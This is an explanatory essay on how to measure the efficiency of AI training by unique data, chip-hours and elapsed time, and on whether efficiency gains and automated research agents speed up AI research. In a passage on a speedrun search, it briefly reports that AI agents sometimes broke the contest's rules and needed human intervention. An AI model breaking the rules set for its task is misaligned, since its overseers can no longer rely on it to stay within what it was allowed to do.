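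| Recipe | Unique tokens | Chips | Hours | Chip-hours | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 billion | 100 | 400 | 40,000 | $120,000 |
| Q | 10 billion | 100 | 40 | 4,000 | $12,000 |
| R | 20 billion | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | $24,000 |

If only 1 billion tokens exist, P is the only recipe that works. On a budget of 5,000 chip-hours it is Q, and with a deadline of one day it is R. (This assumes that Q's batches are too small to keep more than 100 chips busy. Otherwise Q could run on 200 chips and finish in 20 hours.)

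P is ten times as sample-efficient as Q in unique tokens. Q is ten times as compute-efficient as P, if utilisation is the same. R trains twice as fast as Q and 20 times as fast as P. Any of the three could truthfully be called the most efficient, depending on the measure. The numbers are invented, but the equation for steps and samples gives the same relation between Q and R if Q's batch is half the critical batch size and R's is twice the critical batch size.

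A developer with 1 billion tokens and one day can't use any of these recipes, so it has to accept a higher loss or find a fourth recipe. The scarce resource can also change. If a developer with 1 billion tokens licenses 9 billion more, text is no longer the limit, but chip-hours may become one.

In a contest that OpenAI (2026) ran from March to April, entrants had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train a language model, and the program and compressed model together had to fit into 16 megabytes. The score was the error in bits per byte of text, so lower was better. OpenAI's baseline scored 1.2172 before compression and 1.2244 after it. Training the same design for four hours improved the score before compression to 1.1749, but compression raised it to 1.2074, which removed about 60% of the gain from the extra time. Someone with four hours might therefore have gained more from better compression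 than from faster training.

### Chips and time as separate limits

A budget in chip-hours does not distinguish 100 chips for 40 hours from 4,000 chips for one hour. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, an October 2026 study, treats chips and time as separate limits for a developer who has to reuse text, which gives four situations.

| Chips | Time | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ample | Ample | Use whichever recipe gives the lowest loss |
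| Scarce | Ample | Use the same recipe, but process each batch in portions |
| Ample | Scarce | Use larger batches, or spread each step over more chips |
| Scarce | Scarce | Choose the batch size, number of passes and division of work together |

A developer with too few chips to process a whole batch at once can split it into smaller batches and add up their gradients before updating the parameters. The update is the same but takes longer. Using more chips to make up for a lack of time is harder, because optimiser steps have to run one after another.

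The researchers trained models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion unique tokens, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size. The largest model reached a loss of 3.017 with batches of 16 sequences, 2.977 with batches of 64 (about 262,000 tokens) and 3.124 with batches of 512 (about 2.1 million tokens), so an intermediate size worked best. Repeating the run at batch size 64 on two other samples of text changed the loss by less than 0.002, so chance can't explain the differences.

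The small batch needed far more steps to get there. The table converts the study's passes over the text into steps.

| Steps | Batch size (sequences) | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 512 | 8 | 3.124 |
| 3,800 | 64 | 1 | 3.397 |
| 5,700 | 512 | 12 | 3.198 |
| 15,300 | 64 | 4 | 3.108 |
| 30,500 | 64 | 8 | 3.029 |
| 76,300 | 64 | 20 | 2.977 |

If there is time for only 3,800 steps, the large batch is well ahead. It then starts to overfit, and by 15,300 steps the small batch has a lower loss than the large one ever reached. The same reversal appeared in a comparison of different numbers of chips. A large batch on 64 chips gave the lowest loss with a deadline equivalent to 8,000 steps, but a small batch on 16 chips did better when the deadline was extended to 32,000.

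This would be surprising if text were plentiful, because a larger batch gives a more accurate gradient and so shouldn't do worse in the same number of steps. But when text is scarce, a batch four times as large goes through the same collection four times as often by the deadline, and the model starts to fit accidental details. The noise in small batches probably makes such details harder to fit. In support of this, the large batch ended with a lower loss than the small one on the training text and a higher loss on the validation text. The researchers also tried a more direct test, adding artificial noise to large batches, but training became unstable.

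Other remedies for overfitting reduce the small batch's advantage. Cutting the text into new sequences on every pass, using the same parameters for the model's input and output tables, and applying weight decay to those parameters lowered the loss to 2.946 with batches of 64 and 3.030 with batches of 512. The gap narrowed from 0.147 to 0.084.

A developer with 64 chips could use all of them by training four separate models at once, each on 16 chips. This would take no longer than training one model on 16 chips, and averaging the four models' predictions would probably lower the loss further, as it did for Kim and colleagues. The study left ensembles out because they take more compute to run.

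The researchers also extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens. Their fitted curves give 214 passes over the data in batches of 1,536 sequences, or about 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds per step, the run would occupy 6,144 H100 chips for 22.6 years. A large company could supply that many chips, since Meta reports using 32,000 for Llama 4. Spreading each step over eight times as many chips might make the run 3.75 times as fast, according to the study's model of the hardware, but it would still take six years.

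The researchers call this an extreme extrapolation and its numbers illustrative rather than conclusive. It goes to 47 times the size of their largest model and more than 3,000 times the size of their largest text dataset. Their formula for the best batch size rests on 12 observations and is typically off by 29% even for those. The target is also strict, because the run must come within 0.001 of the lowest loss on the fitted curve. In the experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model took a quarter more steps to lower its loss from 2.982 to 2.977. A developer who accepted a slightly higher loss might finish training years sooner.

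### A procedure for choosing

These examples suggest four steps for anyone who has to choose a measure:

1. Name the decision that the measurement is for.
2. Find the resource that limits it.
3. Fix the target performance and the hardware.
4. Report the other resources too.

The choice of measure starts with the decision it will inform, because the same model can be efficient for one purpose and inefficient for another. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) contrasts software inside a device, where the speed of the finished model matters most, with recommendation systems, which companies retrain so often that training cost can matter more.

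A developer can find the scarce resource by asking what would change with 10% more of each. If extra chips would sit idle, chips aren't scarce. If the developer can buy more of the scarce resource, it makes sense to set a performance target and count how much of the resource each method needs to reach it. If the supply is fixed, it is easier to give every method all of it and compare performance, as Slowrun does with text.

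Fixing the target matters because the ranking of methods can change with it, as it did for the two learners whose curves crossed. Each method's learning rate must also have decayed by the time of the comparison. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key et al., 2023) found that several papers claiming faster training had evaluated the older method partway through its learning-rate schedule.

Kaddour and colleagues also propose a way to control for hardware when researchers have to use whatever machine is free. They measure the time per step on one named reference machine, then multiply it by the number of steps the run took elsewhere. The product, which they call reference system time, doesn't depend on which machine did the work. Counting steps alone wouldn't be enough, because a training algorithm can redefine what counts as a step, as *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) explains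 in setting out the AlgoPerf contest.

The report should also include the remaining resources, because some readers will face other limits. Readers can work out most other figures from the number of unique samples, samples processed, steps, training compute, the number and type of chips, and hours.

### A hospital, a university, a laboratory and a policymaker

Suppose a hospital has scans from 500 patients with a rare disease and wants a model that detects it. Even a hundred training passes through so few scans would be quick, so more chips would hardly help. The useful measure is how accurate a model becomes when trained on these patients' scans, or how many patients it needs to reach the accuracy doctors require. The hospital should count patients rather than images, because ten images of one patient contain less information than one image from each of ten patients.

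Testing also uses up scans. If the hospital holds back 100 patients and the model gets 90 of them right, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish this model from one that would get 93% right. A method that needs 50 fewer patients for training is valuable partly because those patients can be used for testing. The hospital should also report what data the model was trained on before these scans. If scans are plentiful but no radiologist has time to label them, the hospital should count labels instead of scans.

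A university group with a single chip for a day is limited by time on that chip, which FLOP measure poorly. In *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022) split the matrices of an image classifier into smaller factors, which greatly reduced the FLOP but made the network slower. Removing the network's normalisation operations saved a lot of time, though the FLOP hardly changed. In both cases, the chip spent much of its time moving data, which FLOP don't count.

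The group also has to know how much training time it has. Kaddour and colleagues tested six methods for speeding up training, with budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on one chip. One of them, layer stacking, starts with a shallow network and later copies its layers to make a deeper one. On a test of following instructions, it raised a model's score from 34.2 to 38.9 with a 6-hour budget. With 24 hours it still scored 38.9, while ordinary training scored 39.5. Layer stacking therefore suits a student who has an afternoon, but not one who has a whole day. With 24 hours, none of the six methods beat ordinary training on such practical tests.

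For a frontier laboratory with plenty of chips and text but only three months to release a model, the right measure is the elapsed time to reach the target on a cluster of the size it will use. A result from eight chips is a poor guide to that time unless the laboratory also knows the critical batch size and the minimum time per step.

Utilisation is a reasonable guide to how well such a run uses its time only because the run is long. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) points out that a job can reach 95% utilisation in every step and still spend only 60% of its elapsed time learning from new data, because utilisation is measured only during training steps. Starting up takes about 0.2% of a three-week language-model run but 34% of a two-and-a-half-hour recommendation job. The laboratory should therefore time its short experiments from launch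 to result.

If the run includes reinforcement learning, generating attempts may take most of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of between 70% and over 90% of each step, though the share was 49% to 58% in the paper's own tests. A developer can use fewer resources to generate each attempt or can learn more from each one. Of the 80 methods the paper compared, only 12 came with evidence of both gains. This is a serious gap for a laboratory with a deadline, because improving one can worsen the other, as when a model learns less from slightly outdated attempts. The paper therefore defines efficiency as the resources needed to reach a target quality.

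The policymaker wants to know who could build a model with a given capability. Unlike in the other cases, the possible builders have different limits, so the best recipe for one may be useless to another. If recipes P, Q and R all give the capability, a rule for training runs above 5,000 chip-hours would apply to P and R but not Q, and a rule for clusters of more than 200 chips would apply only to R. Developers willing to train for longer can use fewer chips, and those with a lot of text can use less compute.

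The policymaker therefore needs to know the requirements of every known recipe, and to estimate how many organisations could meet all the requirements of at least one. Training compute is a good place to start, because every recipe needs chips and a government can observe large purchases of them. But if the compute needed for the capability falls tenfold in a year, as Ho estimates, a threshold set at today's requirement will miss next year's runs. The price in dollars shows who could afford the chips, but not who has private data or can import the chips. And once a developer publishes a finished model, the cost of training it no longer limits who can have the capability. *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* makes a related distinction between the cost of creating a system, which somebody pays once, and the cost of adapting it to each use.

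### One figure or several

Dehghani and colleagues argue that no single measure of efficiency is sufficient, because the ranking of models can change with the measure chosen. In one experiment, they enlarged an image classifier either by adding layers or by making the layers wider.

| Classifier | Billion FLOP per image | Milliseconds per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 narrow layers | 4.43 | 0.64 | 61.8% |
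| 12 wide layers | 4.44 | 0.35 | 58.3% |
| 12 wider layers | 7.80 | 0.68 | 63.3% |

At equal FLOP, the deep network is more accurate than the wide one, but it takes almost twice as long because its layers have to run in order. The widest network takes about as long per image as the deep one and is even more accurate. Dehghani and colleagues recommend plotting performance against every available indicator and limiting any claim of efficiency to the setup in which it was measured.

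Their advice leaves the choice to the reader, who may still need to combine the indicators. A buyer can usually do this by converting them to money. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that people choosing a system for their own product care about its dollar cost, so substitutes such as the number of parameters mislead them. *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* argues more generally that anyone with consistent preferences can in principle combine performance and all the resources into one figure for how useful a system is to them.

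For the three recipes, such a figure might be

total cost = $3 × chip-hours + d × millions of unique tokens + h × hours,

where d is the price of a million tokens and h is what each hour of waiting costs the developer. If text is free and nobody is in a hurry, Q is the cheapest. P becomes cheaper than Q if text costs more than $12 per million tokens and waiting costs nothing. That is expensive for web text but very cheap for expert writing. A specialist who charges $100 for a worked example of 1,000 tokens is charging $100,000 per million. R becomes cheaper than Q if text is free and each hour of waiting costs more than $600. So one figure can represent scarcity quite well, as long as every resource has a price and the prices are those of the person making the decision.

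Constraints often can't be reduced to a single cost in money. No amount of money will get a hospital more patients with a rare disease. A university that already owns its chips pays little for another hour of use, while a company renting the same chips pays the full price. Training benchmarks have had similar trouble measuring cost. DAWNBench accepted cost figures only for entries that ran on public cloud hardware, according to *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018). *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) explains that the organisers couldn't define one measure of cost or power that covered rented machines, privately owned machines and machines not yet on sale.

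Value per dollar can also be the wrong measure for someone who is short of a particular resource. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compares two models doing paid work. GPT-OSS 120B cost about 3% more than GLM 5.2 and finished about 2% sooner. GLM 5.2 produced more value per dollar and per hour, but GPT-OSS 120B produced more per unit of energy. This can happen because the cost depends on which chips a job reserves and for how long, whereas the energy depends on what the chips do in that time. The owner of a data centre that can't get more electricity might therefore prefer GPT-OSS 120B, even though it is slightly worse value for money.

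Several other papers look for a better single figure than FLOP. *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) chose elapsed time, because operations that run in parallel take much less time than the same number in sequence. Kaddour and colleagues accept Dehghani and colleagues' criticism of FLOP and propose reference system time instead. Bartoldson and colleagues found that neither FLOP nor the number of parameters predicts time well enough to replace measuring it. *The Framework Tax* (2023) reports the same problem with FLOP for finished language models, where the software causes delays.

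This is strong evidence against using FLOP to predict speed, but it doesn't make time a sufficient measure. Reference system time on a one-chip machine would favour Q over R, because Q processes half as many tokens, and would ignore R's ability to use 400 chips at once. P would rank last, even for a developer who has no other text. Unlike time, a count of arithmetic operations also doesn't depend on the chip, which is why Hernandez and Brown could use FLOP to compare networks from 2012 and 2019.

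In a full table with ten columns, almost any method will come first in one of them, and its inventor can present that column as the main result. Choosing the main measure before the experiment would prevent this. The other columns can then give quantities instead of prices. *AI Agents That Matter* recommends reporting the number of tokens a system uses beside its dollar cost, so that anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change. Reporting chip-hours, elapsed hours and unique tokens would do the same for a training run. With those three numbers for recipes P, Q and R, readers can apply their own prices or rule out any recipe that exceeds a limit that money can't raise.

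## How each kind of efficiency affects the speed of research

A laboratory that can train models with less compute or in less time may also find its next improvement sooner. OpenAI argued in 2020 that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments of interest for the same time and money, which speeds up later research somewhat as extra chips would. The argument has three premises:

1. AI research advances mainly through experiments.
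2. Cheaper training allows more experiments, and faster training gives quicker answers.
3. More answers, or quicker ones, bring the next improvement sooner.

The way companies use their chips suggests that research depends on experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute that year. The two sources presumably define research and training differently, since many experiments are themselves training runs. But even by the lower figure, research accounted for a quarter of the combined spending.

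Some improvements don't need a full training run, so more efficient training does little to speed up work on them. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that took 1.6 seconds off the NanoGPT speedrun record by rewriting low-level chip code. A programmer can measure the speed of such code in a short test. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give prompts, brief fine-tuning and scaffolding (the software around a finished model) as other examples.

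### A queue of experiments

Efficiency can raise a group's experiment throughput (the number of experiments it finishes per day) or cut its iteration time (the time from starting one experiment to being able to start another that depends on its result). Suppose a group has 1,000 chips, and an experiment at the critical batch size takes 10 chips for 10 days. The group can run 100 experiments at once and finish an average of 10 per day.

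The table compares ways of changing the experiment. The last column gives the time for a project of 12 experiments that must run one after another, with two days of thought after each.

| Change | Chips per experiment | Days per experiment | Experiments finished per day | Days for the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 144 |
| Half the compute, through half as many steps | 10 | 5 | 20 | 84 |
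| Half the compute per step, on half the chips | 5 | 10 | 20 | 144 |
| Twice the chips, perfect scaling | 20 | 5 | 10 | 84 |
| Twice the chips and twice the batch size | 20 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 114 |

Halving the compute per experiment doubles throughput, as would adding another 1,000 chips. It shortens the wait only if the group uses the saving to finish each experiment sooner rather than to run more at once. Doubling the chips per experiment with perfect scaling halves the wait but leaves throughput at 10 experiments a day, because each experiment still uses 100 chip-days.

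Doubling the batch size along with the number of chips is less efficient. By the earlier equation for steps and samples, going from the critical batch size to twice that size cuts the steps by a quarter and raises the samples processed by half. The wait for each experiment therefore falls to 7.5 days, while the compute it uses rises to 150 chip-days.

Thinking time limits the benefit of faster training. Halving the training time makes the project 1.7 times as fast, but even instant training would leave 24 days of thinking, so the project could go at most six times as fast. The larger batch saves 30 days on each project, but the group would finish about 200 projects a year instead of 300.

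That loss matters only if the group has enough ideas to keep its chips busy. In the baseline case, the group could have 120 projects under way, because each project leaves its chips free during the two days of thought. A group of 20 researchers with one project each would use at most 200 chips, so it could double every batch and still have unused chips.

Spare chips can also shorten a sequence of experiments by letting researchers work ahead. Suppose each result is a yes or a no, and the researchers already know what they would try next in either case. They can then run the current experiment and both possible successors at the same time, so the project would take six rounds, or 72 days, and 18 experiments instead of 12. Covering three stages at a time would take 48 days and 28 experiments. But the number of experiments rises quickly, since covering n stages at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 experiments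 per round, and researchers often can't say in advance what they would try after a surprising result.

Separate questions are easier to work on at the same time. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three teams of AI agents worked in parallel on a small language model's architecture, optimiser and training schedule, using five-minute runs on one chip each. They found seven improvements across these areas. An earlier system, Autoresearch, tried one change at a time. This kind of parallel work suits improvements that still help when combined, though the earlier tests of transformer components found that such gains partly overlap.

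### When collecting data is the slow step

Sample efficiency shortens a research project mainly when each experiment needs new data. Suppose a project consists of 12 experiments run one after another, and each takes 20 days for a robot to collect data, 10 days of training and two days of thought. The project takes 384 days. A method that needs half as much data cuts this to 264 days, even if it makes twice as many passes over the data and so trains for just as long. Halving the training time instead would cut the total only to 324 days.

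If all 12 experiments use the same data, the robot collects them once and the project takes 164 days. Halving the amount of data then saves 10 days. If the group instead uses web text it has already stored, halving the amount saves no time.

Reusing a smaller amount of text can slow research down. If a group switched from the earlier recipe Q to P, which needs less text but ten times as many chip-hours, it would finish a tenth as many experiments. Reducing the number of samples processed, as Muon did in the speedrun, speeds research up because it reduces compute.

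### Larger experiments and small substitutes

Savings in compute don't speed up experiments if laboratories use them to train larger models. Suppose a group finishes 10 experiments a day, and a new method halves the compute needed for a given result. If the group then aims for results that take twice as much compute, it still finishes 10 experiments a day, though it may learn more from them about the models it wants to build.

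Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in one of their models. They measure the number of near-frontier experiments by dividing a company's research compute by the compute of its largest training runs. Better algorithms let the company do more with both amounts of compute, so the ratio stays the same. If only near-frontier experiments are useful, compute efficiency doesn't increase the number of useful experiments.

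Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite fit the first claim. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold, so the number of frontier-size runs the stock could support fell by roughly 18% to 34% a year. It is harder to establish that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, because estimates of it are too uncertain to rule out a slowdown. Staff numbers at leading companies also grew two- to threefold a year, which could have hidden a growing shortage of large experiments.

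Forethought also expects researchers to learn from experiments that use ever smaller shares of their compute. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how one recipe will improve with scale is easier than choosing between two, because the recipe that does better at small scale may do worse at large scale. A group that ran only small experiments would have overestimated Muon's advantage over AdamW, which shrank as models grew, and underestimated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which widened.

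Testing each idea at several sizes reduces this risk. Runs at a thousandth, a three-hundredth and a hundredth of the full compute would together use about 1.4% of it, but researchers would still have to extrapolate from the largest test to a run with a hundred times as much compute. Published checks usually extrapolate over a much smaller range. For example, *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Autoresearch kept 20 of roughly 700 changes, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11% and also worked on a model twice as deep.

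### Whether more researchers can replace compute

Another objection applies when AI systems supply most of the research labour. Millions of automated researchers might still have to wait for the same chips. Forethought examines this with a formula that economists use for production:

pace of progress = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where K is compute, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The constant ρ describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, adding labour without compute can raise the pace to at most 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

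| ρ | Highest possible pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no limit |

Estimates from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Forethought considers a value between −0.2 and 0 most likely for AI research, partly because it seems implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. This is an intuition about a situation nobody has observed, and the formula comes from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold.

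Efficiency matters to the argument if K is the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute, because halving the compute per experiment then doubles K without any new chips. If K and L both double, the pace of research doubles whatever the value of ρ, so the limit no longer applies. The disagreement with the frontier-experiments model is therefore about whether researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size while their best models improve.

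Whitfill and Wu estimated how well labour and compute replace each other, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages went with a 2.58% rise in the ratio of compute to staff, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of compute, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

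The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments that the companies could run stays constant. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the estimate depends on how staff numbers moved with prices. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

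### Training each new generation

If AI systems do the research, a better researcher may have to come from a new training run, and the largest runs take months. Eth and Davidson reply that efficiency gains could make each run shorter than the last. A 30-fold gain could cut the length of a run threefold and leave a factor of 10 for a more powerful model. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months, because

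2 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 8.

The twentieth run in this series would last about six hours, so training would have to become more than 200 times as fast within eight months, and making the models better would require further gains. At Ho's estimate of a 10-fold gain a year, compute efficiency would improve less than fivefold in that time. Eth and Davidson's calculation suggests that retraining wouldn't stop an acceleration that was already very fast, but it gives no further reason to expect such an acceleration to begin.

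More chips can shorten the runs too, up to the limits on parallel training. Eth and Davidson note that developers might improve models without retraining them from scratch, for instance with better scaffolding or brief fine-tuning. How much these methods can improve models is an open question.

### What AI agents have found with many experiments

Faster experiments don't guarantee faster discoveries. Two prolific speedrun contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. Each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, so cheaper training would have saved them little money. Their case is unusual, though, because a full speedrun takes less than two minutes.

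AI agents can run experiments day and night, so they are a better test of what many experiments can achieve. In each of the 19 tasks in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave agents the training program behind one speedrun record and asked them to reproduce the next improvement. The agents struggled even with detailed hints. By the spring of 2026 newer agents had set records of their own, so this result no longer describes the best systems.

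Four speedrun records up to April 2026 are credited jointly to an AI system and a person. *Aster* reports speedups of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% for three of them. METR judged all four improvements real but fairly shallow, though many recent human records were no deeper. The fourth system, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months. These records are weak evidence of how productive the agents were, because nobody disclosed how much compute they used, how many attempts failed or how much people guided them.

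Prime Intellect published much more about its search on the step-count track. The 10,000 runs behind its record took about two weeks, on chips that would otherwise have been idle. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, many of which human entrants had published during the search. In a separate round that accepted only new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or spent too long on one method.

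The choice of experiments seems to have mattered more than their number. One agent kept adding components to its optimiser and rarely tested whether the old ones still helped. A thorough round of removing components and retuning the rest improved its result by about 20 steps, a third of its final 60-step lead over the best human entry. Such rounds made up about 5% of all the runs. These figures come from the company that ran the search, which also released the logs.

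METR tried to compare agents with people by measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people when spending less than this amount, and less when spending more. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each for chips and model use, starting from a March 2026 speedrun record. Two older models found no improvements that held up in repeated tests. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. The speedrun's maintainer thought that only about half of this speedup came from changes worth adopting.

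These horizons depend heavily on METR's rough estimate that each 1% improvement takes $2,500 of human labour. At $1,000 per 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. Either way, the agents contributed little compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR thinks people have put into the speedrun. The test also did not cover people working with agents, which may be more productive.

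METR's results give a rough idea of how much such agents would gain from cheaper training. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If they cost half as much, the same budget would pay for 1.5 to 1.8 times as much work. But for the newer models, each doubling of the budget brought a roughly constant extra gain. Halving the cost of experiments would therefore add a little less than one such gain, which is much less than doubling the pace of improvement.

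More recent work also suggests that a lack of ideas limits agents before a lack of experiments does. *Prime Agent* (2026) compared several kinds of software for running agents on the step-count track. With the paper's own software, agents more often tried tests outside the training program that needed little compute, such as simulating a new optimiser on artificial gradients. But the choice of software made little difference to the final records compared with random variation. In *Athanor* (October 2026), agents carried out the whole post-training of a model for about $12,000, and the clearest limit was the lack of diversity in their ideas.

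Agents may be getting better at choosing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. If this improvement is real and continues, each experiment will become more valuable, and so will methods that make experiments cheaper. However, Anthropic was assessing its own model, and good decisions in a test may not lead to discoveries.

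### Whether the gains compound

Even if each improvement speeds up research, progress may not accelerate, because improvements become harder to find. Suppose the group with 1,000 chips needs 1,000 experiments to discover how to halve the compute per experiment. At 10 a day, this takes 100 days. If the next halving takes 2,000 experiments, it also takes 100 days, because the group now finishes 20 a day. If it takes 3,000 experiments, it takes 150 days and progress slows down. If it takes only 1,500, it takes 75 days and progress accelerates.

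*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this balance with a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In its simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether gains compound. Doubling the group's chips would halve all the times in the example above but leave the pattern the same. A rapid run of improvements is therefore weak evidence that gains are compounding.

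Better training methods can speed up later research by reducing the compute that experiments need, and by producing more capable AI systems that do more of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains that let the same chips do more AI research from gains that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. It leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so its results apply only where labour limits the pace of research.

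Cunningham and colleagues ask when these feedbacks would be strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They start from estimates that compute efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. To sustain these rates, tripling compute efficiency would have to make AI systems capable enough to triple research effort. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale based on the *Rosetta Stone* study, a model's score rises by about 6.5 points times the natural logarithm of the factor by which compute increases. A threefold gain therefore adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7.1 points. For 7.1 points to triple research effort, each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

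Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude, and ln 4 / 16 is about 0.09. Meeting the 15% threshold over the same 16 points would have required a roughly tenfold gain in research effort.

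The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it comes from people's impressions of their own work. Labour is also only one part of research effort, so making it four times as fast doesn't make research four times as productive. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would reduce the estimate to about 4% per point.

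On the other hand, the threshold may be too high. It was calculated with compute efficiency growing threefold a year, an estimate based on pre-training up to 2023. With Ho's more recent figure of 10-fold for all of training, and research effort still tripling, the threshold would be about 7% and the 9% estimate would exceed it. But research effort may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, and counting this would raise the threshold again. The calculation is therefore too sensitive to these growth rates to show whether the industry has passed the threshold. In a note on the work, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

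The 9% figure is an average over 16 points, and recent improvements in AI have probably helped researchers more than earlier ones did, so the next point could be worth more than 9%. But an acceleration could also be brief. Agents do best at tasks with results that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and some of these tasks leave little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's peak speed, further work can at most double the program's speed.

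If AI systems also earn money, their developers can buy more chips and data, which adds another source of feedback. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes such economic effects. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors led to explosive growth within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it doesn't help to judge how close today's agents are to achieving it.

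Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models since 2024, how research spending is split between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They would also like laboratories to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, which would directly test how much running more experiments speeds up research.
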